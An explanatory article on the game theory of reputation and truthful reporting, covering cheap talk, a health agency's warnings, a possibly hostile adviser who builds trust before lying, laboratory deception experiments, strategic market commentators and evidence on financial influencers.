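# Whether reputational costs for misreporting can make a self-interested source truthful, and when they fail to deter deception

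## The basic condition for truthful reporting

In game theory, a reputation is what other people believe about someone's honesty, bias or skill, given that person's record. Theorists study it partly because a source often knows something that a receiver needs in order to decide well, and would gain if the receiver believed something false. For example, a seller knows the faults of a used phone, and an adviser knows which investment pays the adviser a commission. The receiver cannot check the report when it arrives, but the facts often come out later, and people may then stop listening to the source. The reputational penalty is the future benefit that a source loses when its reputation falls. A short calculation shows when fear of that penalty makes truthful reporting the source's best choice.

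A report is truthful here if it matches what the source privately believes, even if the source is mistaken about the world. Any other report is a misreport, even if it happens to be correct.

### Why a single warning carries no information

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, describe a health agency that monitors an infectious disease. In each period the risk of infection is either high or low, and the agency sees which it is, then reports "high" or "low" to the public. Precautions are a nuisance, so people want to take them only when the risk is high, but the agency wants people to take them always.

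Suppose the chance of high risk, m, is below one half and the same in every period, whatever happened before. The agency earns 1 in each period when people take precautions and 0 otherwise. People earn 1 when their behaviour fits the risk and 0 otherwise. In the numbers below, m is 0.3.

The agency's reports are cheap talk, meaning that the agency gives up nothing by sending them and nobody can check them on receipt. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) sets out the standard model of such messages. In the model, the two sides' interests differ to some degree, and the source reveals only the range in which its observation lies. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a small example. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the receiver wants to choose an action equal to the truth, and the source wants an action 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a source that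 saw 0 would claim 1/4, because the action would then be 1/16 from the one it wants instead of 3/16. Truthful reporting of exact values therefore cannot be sustained, but for some probabilities of the four values, truthful reporting of only "lower half" or "upper half" can be.

The health agency is a harder case, since it wants the same action whatever the risk. To see what follows, one needs the idea of an equilibrium: a set of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. "Beliefs that fit" means that people interpret a warning by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that the agency always reports "high" when the risk is high, and also does so with probability p when the risk is low. After a warning, the chance that the risk really is high is

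m / (m + (1 − m)·p).

If the agency never misreports, p is 0 and a warning makes high risk certain. If it always warns, p is 1 and the formula gives 0.3, the probability people gave to high risk before the warning. At p = 3/7 the probability is one half, and people are indifferent about heeding the warning.

If the agency reports only once and people trust its warnings, it gains by warning in the low-risk case too, so p goes to 1 and people are better off ignoring the warnings. The result is babbling, an outcome in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. According to Wolitzky, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome when a source always wants the same one of two actions. Both sides do worse than they would with truthful, trusted warnings. The agency earns 0 instead of 0.3 on average, and people guess right 70% of the time instead of always.

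Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, notes that subjects in earlier experiments conveyed more information than equilibrium predicts, though they conveyed less as their interests moved further apart. Woon's own experiment found the same extra communication when subjects wrote in ordinary language. Theory therefore probably understates the honesty of strangers who meet once, but it correctly predicts that they communicate less as their interests diverge.

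### The calculation

Repeated interaction gives the agency future benefits that it could lose by misreporting. How much those benefits are worth to it now depends on its discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a benefit next period relative to the same benefit today. At d = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. The discount factor can also account for the chance that there will be no next period.

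Suppose people trust the agency at first. They take precautions after a "high" report and none after a "low" one until they catch a misreport, and from then on they ignore the agency for good. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that people later recognise a misreport. For now, any detection happens before the next report.

A truthful agency earns 1 in high-risk periods and 0 in the rest, so it averages m per period. The whole stream, counted from the start of any period, is worth

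V = m + d·m + d²·m + … = m / (1 − d).

With m = 0.3 and d = 0.9, V is 3. The agency faces no temptation when the risk is high, because the truth is then also what it wants people to hear. When the risk is low, it compares two amounts:

- truthful report: 0 today, then d·V
- misreport: 1 today, then (1 − q)·d·V

Truth is at least as good when q·d·V is 1 or more, that is, when the expected loss of future trust covers today's gain. Putting m/(1 − d) in place of V and rearranging gives the basic condition:

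**d ≥ 1 / (1 + q·m)**

When q is 1, this is the patience requirement that Mathevet and colleagues impose throughout their paper, in which the public always learns the true risk at the end of the period.

It is enough to check whether a single misreport benefits the agency. If nobody notices it, the agency faces the same choice as before, so a long run of misreports benefits the agency only if the first one does. Total expected payoffs give the same result. At d = 0.9 and q = 0.25, an agency that warns in every period until people catch it has an expected total of about 3.9, compared with 3 for a truthful agency. At q = 1, the expected total from the same plan is about 1.4.

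The condition for truthful reporting quickly becomes harder to meet as detection becomes less likely. In the last column below, d is only the probability that the relationship survives into the next period, so the condition requires an expected length of at least 1 + 1/(q·m) periods.

| Detection probability q | Lowest d at which truth pays (m = 0.3) | Expected length of relationship |
|---|---|---|
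| 1 | 0.77 | 4.3 periods |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 14.3 periods |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 67.7 periods |

To stay truthful, an agency whose lies are caught one time in twenty has to care about a future about sixteen times as long as one whose lies are always caught. Truthfulness is also harder to sustain when high risk is rare, because a truthful agency benefits from trust only in periods when it has a real warning to give. If high risk came one period in ten instead of three in ten, the minimum discount factor at perfect detection would rise from 0.77 to 0.91.

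At q = 0 the condition requires d = 1, which no source meets. But even if the truth never comes out, people can still count messages, as Jain (2026) points out in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*. If they know that the risk is high in 30% of periods, they can heed warnings up to that share and treat any further warning as "low". The agency can then choose only when to issue its warnings, and since it gains the same from precautions in any period, it loses nothing by issuing them when the risk is high. This discipline is weak because it leaves the agency indifferent, whereas the threat of lost trust would give it a reason to be truthful. The result also depends on how equilibrium is defined. Jain's equilibria tolerate very small gains from deviating, and Jain reports that Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), using a stricter definition, found that repetition makes no difference for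 a source with these preferences.

### Bigger stakes and slower exposure

So far every period has mattered equally. Suppose that precautions today are worth G to the agency instead of 1, perhaps because its budget is up for renewal, and that later periods go back to normal. The future it puts at risk is unchanged, so truth pays only while

G ≤ q·d·m / (1 − d).

With d = 0.9 and q = 1, the limit is 2.7. An agency with a spotless record will therefore misreport when the stakes reach three times the usual, and people could not predict this from its record alone. If they know the stakes, they have reason to doubt its warning in that period. More patience raises the limit (to 29.7 at d = 0.99) but does not remove it. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.25, the limit is 0.675, so the agency misreports even at ordinary stakes.

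Even a short delay before trust is lost can make misreporting worthwhile. Suppose d is still 0.9 and exposure is certain, but people go on trusting the agency for a while after the misreport. An agency that knows it will be exposed has no reputation left to protect, so it warns in every period until then. If the delay gives it one extra period of trust, it gains 1.63 in today's terms from misreporting and loses 2.43, so truthful reporting is still better for it. With two extra periods, it gains 2.197 and loses 2.187, so misreporting is slightly better.

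### Assumptions behind the condition

The derivation assumes that people never accuse a truthful agency by mistake. Suppose instead that in each period there is a 5% chance that they do, and that they then abandon the agency for good. The value of an honest future falls from 3 to about 2.1, and the highest stakes at which the agency does better by telling the truth fall from 2.7 to about 1.8. A source that expects to lose its reputation anyway has less reason to protect it. Sources who make honest errors, as market commentators often do, are in this position.

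A second assumption is that receivers carry out the punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that they would. In the same two-state game, played by a salesperson and a customer, the threat of permanent distrust holds up under the usual definition of equilibrium, because ignoring an empty message is the best a receiver can do. But permanent distrust hurts both parties, so once they are in it, both would rather start again. A source that expects this reconciliation has less to fear from lying.

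Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore ask which outcomes survive if the source and receiver can always renegotiate, and they show that none gives the receiver nearly as much as full truth with full trust would. The best outcomes are compromises, such as one in which the source stays truthful and the receiver sometimes does what the source wants even when the report gives no reason to. With the numbers of the health example and a very patient agency, their formula implies that people would have to take unneeded precautions in more than 23% of low-risk periods to keep the agency truthful.

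The force of this objection depends on the audience. A minister and a senior official can repair their relationship, and a parent and child certainly do. But a crowd of strangers has nobody to negotiate for it, and it makes sense for each member to ignore the agency as long as its warnings are uninformative.

Some laboratory evidence supports the doubters. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, had subjects play a repeated game in which honest revelation was available as an equilibrium, but play mostly looked like babbling. They trace the failure to disagreement over how to share the gains from information. Honest revelation emerged when subjects could coordinate on paying the informed side an "information rent". Meeting the basic condition makes truthful reporting possible but does not guarantee it, because babbling remains an equilibrium of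 the repeated game for any d and any q.

The third assumption is that there is no last period that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the government has announced that it will close the agency after ten periods. In period ten the agency has no future to protect, so it will warn whatever the risk, and people will ignore it. Because people will ignore it in period ten however it behaves in period nine, a misreport in period nine does it no harm, and people ignore that warning as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier period back to the first. The result is the same however patient the agency is, however surely people would catch a misreport, and whether there are ten periods or a thousand. An uncertain end does not cause this problem, since the discount factor already allows for it.

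The conclusion conflicts with common sense, a problem theorists first noticed in another game. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, describes the chain store paradox, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A store faces a known number of potential competitors one after another and can either fight each entrant at a loss or make room for it. By backward induction, the store never fights and every competitor enters. But if there were a thousand competitors and the store had fought the first hundred, the next would surely hesitate. Theorists usually resolve the paradox by dropping the assumption that everyone knows what kind of player the store is. Even a small chance that the store always fights then keeps competitors out until near the end. Similarly, a small chance that a source is honest by nature can give a self-interested source a reason to report truthfully.

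Backward induction also gives a different result when the penalty is money. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) considers a customer with solar panels who reports electricity use to a utility over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the meter shows the customer's full consumption with probability p and zero otherwise. The customer pays for the electricity they report, plus a penalty at rate r on any change from the previous report. A customer who has been truthful so far and reports zero in the final round saves the price of the electricity but pays r times that amount, so any r above 1 deters lying in that round. Lying is hardest to deter in the first round, because there is no earlier report to contradict. When p is 0.25, the lowest rate that keeps the customer truthful throughout is 7 in a two-round game and about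 4.1 in a ten-round game.

### Three forms of penalty

The two examples differ in what the source actually loses, and the literature has three main ways of modelling that loss.

Misreporting can damage a source's reputation by changing what others believe about its type. Wolitzky defines a player's reputation as the probability that others assign to it being a particular type, such as an honest type that always reports truthfully, rather than a strategic type that does so only when it benefits. A proven misreport reduces the probability of the honest type to zero, because an honest type would never have sent it. A truthful report that visibly hurt the source's own interests raises that probability. This is the natural model for an adviser who may secretly be an enemy.

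Another reputational cost is a fall in a public score, which changes by a fixed rule regardless of what anyone thinks of the source's character. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) analyses an online marketplace where each buyer appears once and has no motive to punish anybody, but reads the seller's score and buys accordingly. Only detected misreports lower the score. *Persuasion for the long run* proves that when all feedback about past accuracy is public, persuasion often requires punishments that are actually carried out and waste value, even with perfect monitoring, and that coarse summary statistics can avoid this waste. Trust in the health example works like a score with two levels, clean and caught, where a source that has been caught cannot return to clean.

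The third is a direct cost in the source's payoff, such as a fine, the effort of forging documents, or guilt. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it between the extremes of cheap talk, where a source can say anything without penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where it can withhold information but cannot lie.

Audience beliefs and scores hurt a source only through its future dealings, so they deter misreporting less as those dealings near their end or as the current stakes grow. A direct cost, such as the fine a company faces for misstating its accounts, still applies in the last dealing. A seller on a rating platform mostly has a score to lose, while a commentator or credit rating agency mostly has the beliefs of its audience.

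## An adviser who may be an enemy

In the health example, people knew exactly what the agency wanted, but a receiver is often less sure of an adviser's motives. A financial adviser may want the client to prosper or may be getting rid of a bad investment, and an informant may be working for the other side. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who has to decide whether to trust such an adviser. In the simplest version, the adviser is either a friend, who reports truthfully, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to get things wrong. The two meet repeatedly, and after each report the receiver finds out whether it was true.

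A friend and an enemy can make the same promises, so only a record of reliable behaviour can earn trust. That gives the enemy a reason to tell the truth for a while. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the enemy's true reports as investing in a reputation and its lies as exploiting it. The receiver benefits in the meantime, since true advice is useful whoever gives it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) apply Sobel's idea to politics in *Reputation Pays* and note that such partnerships last until one side exploits the trust it has built.

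Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give a wartime example. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence took over some of the radio transmitters that the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, used to report to Moscow. The Germans kept them running and sent Moscow accurate and important information, presumably to keep its trust until a false message could do the most damage. The plan did not quite succeed. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), the network's leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate after his arrest and got a warning through to Moscow.

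### A two-round example

The following game adapts Sobel's set-up, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. In each of two rounds, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal chances. The adviser sees the state and makes a report, which may be false. The receiver then picks a number between 0 and 1, trying to match the state, and afterwards learns what the state was. The receiver's loss is that round's stakes times the squared error, and an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. Both sides know the stakes, which are x1 in round one and x2 in round two. At the start, the receiver thinks the adviser is a friend with probability p, which for now is at least one half.

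With this kind of loss, the receiver does best by picking the probability that the state is 1. A receiver who thinks either report is true with probability 0.8 picks 0.8 after a report of "1" and 0.2 after a report of "0".

Round two is the last, so an enemy who has not lied so far lies then, because there is no later round in which a good reputation would help it. The receiver knows this and believes the report only with probability p, so it picks a number 1 − p away from the report. If the report is false, that number is p away from the truth, and the enemy gains p²·x2. A true report would give the enemy only (1 − p)²·x2.

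An enemy who lied in round one is in a different position, because the receiver now knows for certain that the adviser is no friend, and no number of true reports can change that. If a known enemy always lied, the receiver would simply believe the opposite, so the enemy has to report at random. The receiver ignores it and picks one half, and the enemy gains x2/4. (Exposure costs the enemy less than it cost the health agency, because an enemy gains something even from a receiver who is merely ignorant.)

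Now suppose that in round one the receiver expects a true report from friend and enemy alike, and so takes the report at face value. The enemy compares:

- true report: 0 now, then p²·x2
- lie: x1 now, then x2/4

Telling the truth is at least as good when

**x1 ≤ (p² − 1/4)·x2.**

With p = 0.8, the bracket is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, so an enemy who expects stakes of 100 in round two will tell the truth in round one if the stakes there are 39 or less.

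At p = 1/2 the bracket is zero, and below one half the incentive vanishes. If p is 0.4, the receiver already thinks an enemy more likely than a friend. If an enemy were sure to lie in round two, the receiver would do better to believe the opposite of the report, so the enemy again has to mix true and false reports until they are uninformative. It gains x2/4, the same as it would after exposure. Since avoiding exposure gains it nothing, it might as well take x1 now, however small x1 is. Even so, the enemy does not lie every time. If the receiver expects some enemies to lie in round one, a true report raises p. With p at 0.4, the enemy has to lie more than a third of the time for a true report to lift the receiver's trust above one half.

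Something similar happens at p = 0.8 when the early stakes are too large for the enemy always to be truthful.

| Stakes in round one, relative to round two | What the enemy does in round one | Probability of a friend after a true report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 or less | always tells the truth | 0.80 |
| 1 | lies 83% of the time | 0.96 |
| 1.25 or more | always lies | 1.00 |

In the first row, a true report does not change the receiver's opinion, because a friend and an enemy would both have sent it. Many such reports together would be no more informative. A spotless record is therefore weak evidence of good intentions when the adviser has reported only on small matters and a large one is still to come. The record is a good guide to how the adviser will behave in the next small matter but a poor one when a lot is at stake. A true report is strong evidence only if an enemy would have given up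 a lot by sending it.

The basic condition for truthful reporting also failed when the stakes were high, but in that case everybody knew the source's motives and could predict the temptation to lie. An adviser who is secretly an enemy can tell the truth at first so that people believe a later lie. Ettinger and Jehiel retell a story from the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter named Vincent, who would steer the first customer in a large party towards a cheaper starter. This made him seem to be on the customers' side, and he then recommended the most expensive wine.

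An adversary can use the same tactic to hide what it knows. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy whom the target knows to be hostile but who may have a source of secret intelligence. The spy leaves its information unused for a while to look ignorant, and the target becomes less guarded.

### What people do in the laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel tested a longer version of this game on 417 subjects, most of them undergraduates in Paris. Each game had twenty periods, with the same reports, choices and squared-error payoffs as in the illustration, and the fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people, who earned more the further receivers' choices were from the truth. Subjects in the main treatment played five games, each with a new partner.

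The experimenters gave each human sender 9 to 11 lies to use up over the twenty periods, so the main treatment tested when people lie and could not show whether they would prefer to tell the truth. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time, but nobody told them that senders profited from receivers' mistakes.

Ettinger and Jehiel computed the game's only equilibrium. As long as the receiver has not seen a lie, the number they pick should differ from the report by the probability that the report is false.

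| Period | Chance that an enemy who has not yet lied does so now | Best distance between the report and the receiver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.08 |
| 5 (counts five times) | 100% | 0.35 |
| 6 onwards | – | 0 |

Since the chance that the adviser is a friend starts at only 0.2, the enemies cannot all be truthful early on. An enemy who has not yet lied becomes less willing to do so as the important fifth period approaches. But if all enemies waited until then, receivers would fully believe the early reports and be very suspicious in period five, and an enemy would do better to lie earlier. In equilibrium, an enemy earns about 238 points over the first five periods no matter when it first lies. About 14% of enemies should tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth period. A receiver should grow steadily more trusting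 for four periods and then suddenly become wary.

Human senders used this tactic 28% of the time, twice the equilibrium rate. Senders who waited until period five to lie earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. A sender whom the receiver ignored from the start would have earned 225.

Receivers responded well once they had seen a lie, choosing numbers 0.475 away from the report on average, close to the 0.5 that means ignoring it. They responded less accurately to a clean record. The average distance fell slowly, from 0.33 in period one to a little over 0.285 in period five, so they were too cautious in the early periods and no more cautious in period five, which mattered most. By then, a sender with a clean record was slightly more likely to be a person about to lie (28% of the four in five who were human, or about 22% of all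 senders) than a computer (20%), so the best choice would have been close to 0.5.

Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that most receivers reasoned too coarsely. Told that human senders lie half the time, such a receiver assumes that a human has a 50% chance of lying in every period, and so would tell the truth four times in a row only once in sixteen tries. After four true reports, the receiver compares 0.2 (a computer) with 0.8/16 = 0.05 (a human), concludes that there is an 80% chance that the sender is a computer, and expects a lie in period five with a probability of only 10%. The receiver overlooks that a human sender would choose when to lie.

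Of the receivers who saw no lie in the first four periods, 57% kept growing more trusting through period five, as coarse reasoning implies, and 24% became warier in period five. The wary group earned 695 points over the five periods and the trusting group earned 615. Ettinger and Jehiel find that a model with three-quarters coarse players and one-quarter rational players fits these results well. However, they chose the one-quarter share to match the 28% of senders who waited, so matching that figure does not test the model.

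The other treatments are a better test of the two theories, but the results are mixed. When only one sender in ten was a computer, about a quarter of human senders still waited until period five to lie, compared with 7.5% in equilibrium. That favours the coarse-reasoning account. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, the share fell to 19%. That is close to the equilibrium figure of 18%, but in equilibrium the share should have risen, from 14%. When the game ended straight after period five, only 5% waited. Neither theory explains that. In equilibrium, removing the last fifteen periods should make no difference, because every enemy has lied by then.

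Experience helped receivers. In the last two games of the main treatment, 30% of those who had already met a sender who waited and then lied became warier in period five, compared with 3% of those who had not. In the treatment where everyone knew the senders' payoffs, waiting to lie earned senders clearly more than lying early in the first two games, but not in the last three. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that a deceiver who keeps meeting inexperienced people can still do well from the tactic. The forced lies were not the only cause of the deception. In the 2016 version, Ettinger and Jehiel also let senders lie as often as they liked, and almost all lied at least once.

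### Starting small

If the danger comes from a jump in the stakes, one remedy is to control how they grow. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that it can be best to begin with minor decisions and move on to major ones as trust builds. In its model, it is the receiver who may have hidden motives. For instance, a manufacturer recommends prices to a retailer without knowing whether the retailer secretly prefers higher ones. A biased retailer wants a price that exceeds the right one by an amount b. If it ever sets that price, it reveals its bias, and the manufacturer stops telling it the truth.

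In the first period of a two-period example, a biased retailer that makes the right decision anyway loses b² times the current stakes. In return, it gets accurate information in the second period, which is worth a quarter of the stakes then. It will make the right decision in the first period only if the later stakes are at least 4b² times the earlier ones, which is four times when b is 1 and sixteen times when b is 2. The larger the possible conflict of interest, b, the smaller the relationship has to start and the faster it has to grow. With many periods, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly towards the end.

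This arrangement keeps information flowing, but it does not stop biased retailers from eventually acting on their bias. Suppose b = 1 and the initial probability that the retailer is biased is 0.6. With the stakes at the four-to-one ratio, a biased retailer is indifferent between behaving and not behaving, and in equilibrium one relationship in five ends in an early betrayal. If the first period passes without one, the probability of bias falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. In the second period, which carries 80% of the total stakes, every remaining biased retailer makes the decision it prefers, which happens in 40% of relationships. The manufacturer accepts this because it prefers a biased partner's informed decision to an uninformed one.

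The remedy has similar limits when the adviser may be an enemy. In the two-round illustration, suppose p is 0.8 and the receiver has total stakes of 100 to divide between the rounds. If all the stakes depend on a single report, the receiver's expected loss is 16. With 28 in round one and 72 in round two, an enemy tells the truth in round one and the loss falls to 11.5. Putting roughly 43 in round one reduces the loss further, to about 10.4, because about 60% of enemies then lie in round one and expose themselves while less is at stake. A trial period therefore works partly because its stakes are high enough to tempt some enemies to lie. The other 40% tell the truth in round one and lie in round two.

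Adding rounds postpones this moment, but the relationship still has a last and largest decision. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents whom two rival intelligence agencies coerce into working for both, also implies that the arrangement must eventually collapse, partly because both agencies keep learning and the game has a fixed end. Starting small also requires someone to choose the order of decisions. An investor can give a new adviser a small account first, but an army cannot arrange for its spies to report on minor skirmishes for a year before the enemy launches a major offensive.

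Raising the stakes gradually also does not deter lies that are never detected. The argument so far has assumed that the receiver learns after each round whether the report was true. An experiment by Villeval and co-authors suggests how people respond when that is uncertain. Subjects with a reputation to protect switched from lies that the other party could later detect to lies that they could plausibly deny. An adviser with that option can profit from deceiving the receiver and still keep its reputation.

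## A market commentator whose honest errors look like lies

In Sobel's friend-or-enemy game, a single false report exposed an enemy, because a friend always knew the truth. Few real advisers know that much. Even someone with good information about a company will sometimes be wrong in good faith, so a false report doesn't prove dishonesty. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to company insiders and market gurus whose private information is imperfect. They found that an opportunist among them can repeatedly move prices with distorted announcements "without ever being fully found out".

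### How a false call pays

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal chances, so it trades at $50. A commentator has private information that is right 80% of the time. The commentator announces "good" or "bad", the price moves to whatever followers now think the share is worth, and the commentator then buys or sells one share at that price. Nobody sees the trade, and it is too small to affect the price.

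Suppose the commentator's information is good, so the share is worth $80 on average. If followers believe every call, a truthful "good" raises the price to $80, and the commentator makes no profit. A false "bad" lowers the price to $20, and the commentator buys for $20 a share worth $80. If nobody listened, the price would stay at $50 and the commentator would make $30 from its information alone. A strategic commentator therefore wants followers to trust it mainly so that it can mislead them. An honest commentator reports what its information indicates and forgoes the profit.

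### What one wrong call reveals

An honest commentator is wrong 20% of the time. A strategic one that lies with probability x is wrong more often, with probability 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x), or 0.2 + 0.6x. (Some of its lies come out right by accident, when its information was wrong.) If followers start with even odds that the commentator is honest, Bayes' rule puts the chance of honesty after one wrong call at

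0.2 / (0.4 + 0.6x).

| How often followers expect strategic commentators to lie | How often those commentators are wrong | Belief in honesty after one wrong call | Calls it typically takes for belief to fall from 0.50 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 80% | 0.20 | 4 |
| half the time | 50% | 0.29 | 13 |
| one time in ten | 26% | 0.43 | 280 |
| never | 20% | 0.50 | – |

The last column assumes that the commentator lies at the rate followers expect. A commentator that always lies loses its following within a few calls. One that lies a tenth of the time and makes one call a week can continue for about five years before followers can tell from its record that it lies.

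### Why full honesty undoes itself

In the bottom row of the table, followers expect even strategic commentators to tell the truth, so they put every wrong call down to bad luck, and belief in honesty stays at 0.50. A lie then does no harm to the commentator's reputation and earns it $60. So a strategic commentator would lie, and followers would be wrong to expect the truth. Some lying has to persist, because errors damage a commentator's reputation only if followers suspect lying.

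A source that knows the truth for certain cannot pass off a false report as an honest mistake. Such a report exposes it even if followers expected everyone to be truthful, so the threat of exposure can keep it truthful every time.

A two-call version of the example shows how much difference this makes. Followers start out 90% sure that the commentator is honest. A strategic commentator always lies on the second and last call, and it earns more from that lie when followers trust it more, from $30 a share if they have stopped listening to $54 if they are still 90% sure it is honest. The table gives the equilibrium chance that it lies on the first call for different numbers of shares it can trade on the second.

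| Shares traded on the second call for each share on the first | Commentator's information is always right | Information is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always lies | always lies |
| 10 | never lies | lies 49% of the time |
| 100 | never lies | lies 5% of the time |
| 1,000 | never lies | lies 0.5% of the time |

With perfect information, the commentator is truthful on the first call if the second is worth at least 2.5 times as much. With imperfect information, no value of the second call is high enough to ensure truthfulness, because a wrong call damages the commentator's reputation less as lying becomes rarer. When strategic commentators lie 5% of the time, one wrong call lowers the belief that the commentator is honest only from 0.90 to 0.89, and the second call must be worth a hundred times the first for that drop to outweigh the gain from lying.

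The argument applies when the penalty works only through followers' beliefs about whether the commentator is honest or strategic. Followers could instead agree to stop following any commentator who makes a wrong call, whatever they believe about its honesty, much as people abandoned the health agency after a false alarm. But an honest commentator who is wrong one time in five would last only five calls on average. The threat is also hard to believe, because as long as followers think the commentator is more likely honest than not, its calls are informative even if every strategic commentator lies, and each follower does better to keep listening.

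Another assumption is that some commentators are honest by nature. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* drops it and considers a trader whose disclosures the market ignores for a while after they have pushed the price the wrong way. If the trader cares enough about future profits, its disclosures can still be informative. Followers have an easier time in this setting than in Benabou and Laroque's, however, because an informed trader knows what the asset is really worth.

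### When more messages don't help

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that followers who reason perfectly may still be unable to tell whether a source is honest, even after an endless series of reports. In their model, a source reports on one fixed question, such as whether a company is sound. It receives a stream of clues, each right 75% of the time, and sends a message after each one. An honest source passes the clues on, while a promoter who wants everyone to buy ignores them and makes each message favourable with 75% probability.

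Followers who hear 75% favourable messages know that either the company is sound or they are listening to a promoter. If they started with even odds on both questions, they conclude that the company is sound with probability two thirds, and further messages do not change their minds. The promoter has to include some bad news, since sending only good news would expose it as a promoter. Cheng and Hsiaw call this imitation doublespeak. In another form, a hostile source reverses every clue, so trusting and distrustful followers draw opposite conclusions from the same messages.

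Cheng and Hsiaw then let followers pay a fixed cost to learn the truth before they act. A follower who is two-thirds sure will pay if checking costs less than a third of the loss from a wrong decision, while one who is 95% sure won't pay even a tenth of that loss. Followers whom the promoter has thoroughly convinced therefore don't check. Checking reduces the promoter's gains, but never enough to make truthful reporting the better choice. If everybody expected the truth, nobody would check, and the same circularity rules out full honesty in Benabou and Laroque's model.

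Reputation works better here, provided that the truth comes out after followers have acted and the source still cares what they think of it. Luck averages out over an endless series of messages, so if an unsound company got 75% favourable reports, they must have come from a promoter. The promoter then loses its whole reputation, so it will be truthful if that reputation is worth more to it than misleading everybody. A promoter whom followers initially trust at 60% has twice as much to lose as one they trust at 30%. Benabou and Laroque's commentator avoids being exposed this way because each call is about a new question, so each error could be an honest mistake.

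Reputation can also backfire. Cheng and Hsiaw find a middle range of reputational concern in which the source cares too much to use doublespeak but not enough to be truthful. The only outcome left is babbling, and followers may learn less than they would from a source with no reputation to worry about.

### Commentators on social media

In all these models, followers try to learn from a commentator's record. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, tested whether real followers do, using 72 million messages posted by 29,475 people on StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. The messages date from July 2013 to January 2017, according to LeCompte, in *Stocktwits Tweeters as Investing Experts*. For each person, Kakhbod and colleagues measured how shares performed, adjusted for risk, over the 20 trading days after a positive or negative message, and used a statistical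 model to separate skill from luck.

| Group | Share of commentators | Average monthly return from following them, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0 |
| "Antiskilled" | 55% | −2.3% |

The median commentator's measured return was −0.37% a month, with a standard error of 2.86 percentage points, so it was hard to tell from an individual record whether a commentator's advice was good or harmful. About one commentator in five had a return that differed from zero by more than luck would normally explain.

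Followers nevertheless had some evidence of which commentators were skilled, yet skilled commentators had fewer followers than the others. The antiskilled posted more often, were more optimistic and tended to recommend shares that had just gone up. Followers could have profited by doing the opposite of what the antiskilled advised, as they would with a known liar.

It is harder to say how much of the bad advice was dishonest. Kakhbod and colleagues mention conflicts of interest as one cause, along with overconfidence and chasing past returns, but their data do not include the commentators' own trades. They argue that if people built a following with good advice and then exploited it, skill would not last. They find that it does last, which is evidence against this being the usual pattern. The test is weak, though, because it compares first-year estimates with estimates for the whole period,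 which includes the first year.

Later research is mixed on whether people can pick good advisers. An analysis by Papies, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?*, found that subscriber numbers, average views and verified status did not predict better results for followers. Only a focus on cryptocurrency made a significant difference. Hull and Qi's *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* used records of investment decisions in four Nordic countries and found that investors tend to follow people with high returns for the risk they take. Followers also copy them, and the overlap between a follower's holdings and the influencer's rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, according to NUS IREUS, a research institute in Singapore. A reputation for results seems to matter somewhat in that setting, perhaps because a trading record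 is harder to embellish than a stream of opinions.

Optional checking doesn't seem to protect people much either. InvestmentNews' *Despite doing their own research...* (2026) reports a survey by the foundation of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, which found that investors who followed financial influencers were significantly more likely to fall for fraud. The foundation's researchers suspected overconfidence more than a lack of research, though the survey can't show that following influencers was the cause. Some victims don't learn even from a loss. Dolan (2026), in *Who really buys into pump-and-dump stock scams?*, describes a study of 470 schemes and 110,000 investor accounts in which some buyers went on to buy into more schemes.

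### Limiting the trades

The crudest way to exploit followers needs no inside information. A promoter buys the share in the example at $50, calls it "good", and sells to followers at $80. US lawyers call this scalping. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a federal judge in New York denied a new trial to a trader liable for a $2.5 million scalping fraud, ruling that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had plenty of evidence.

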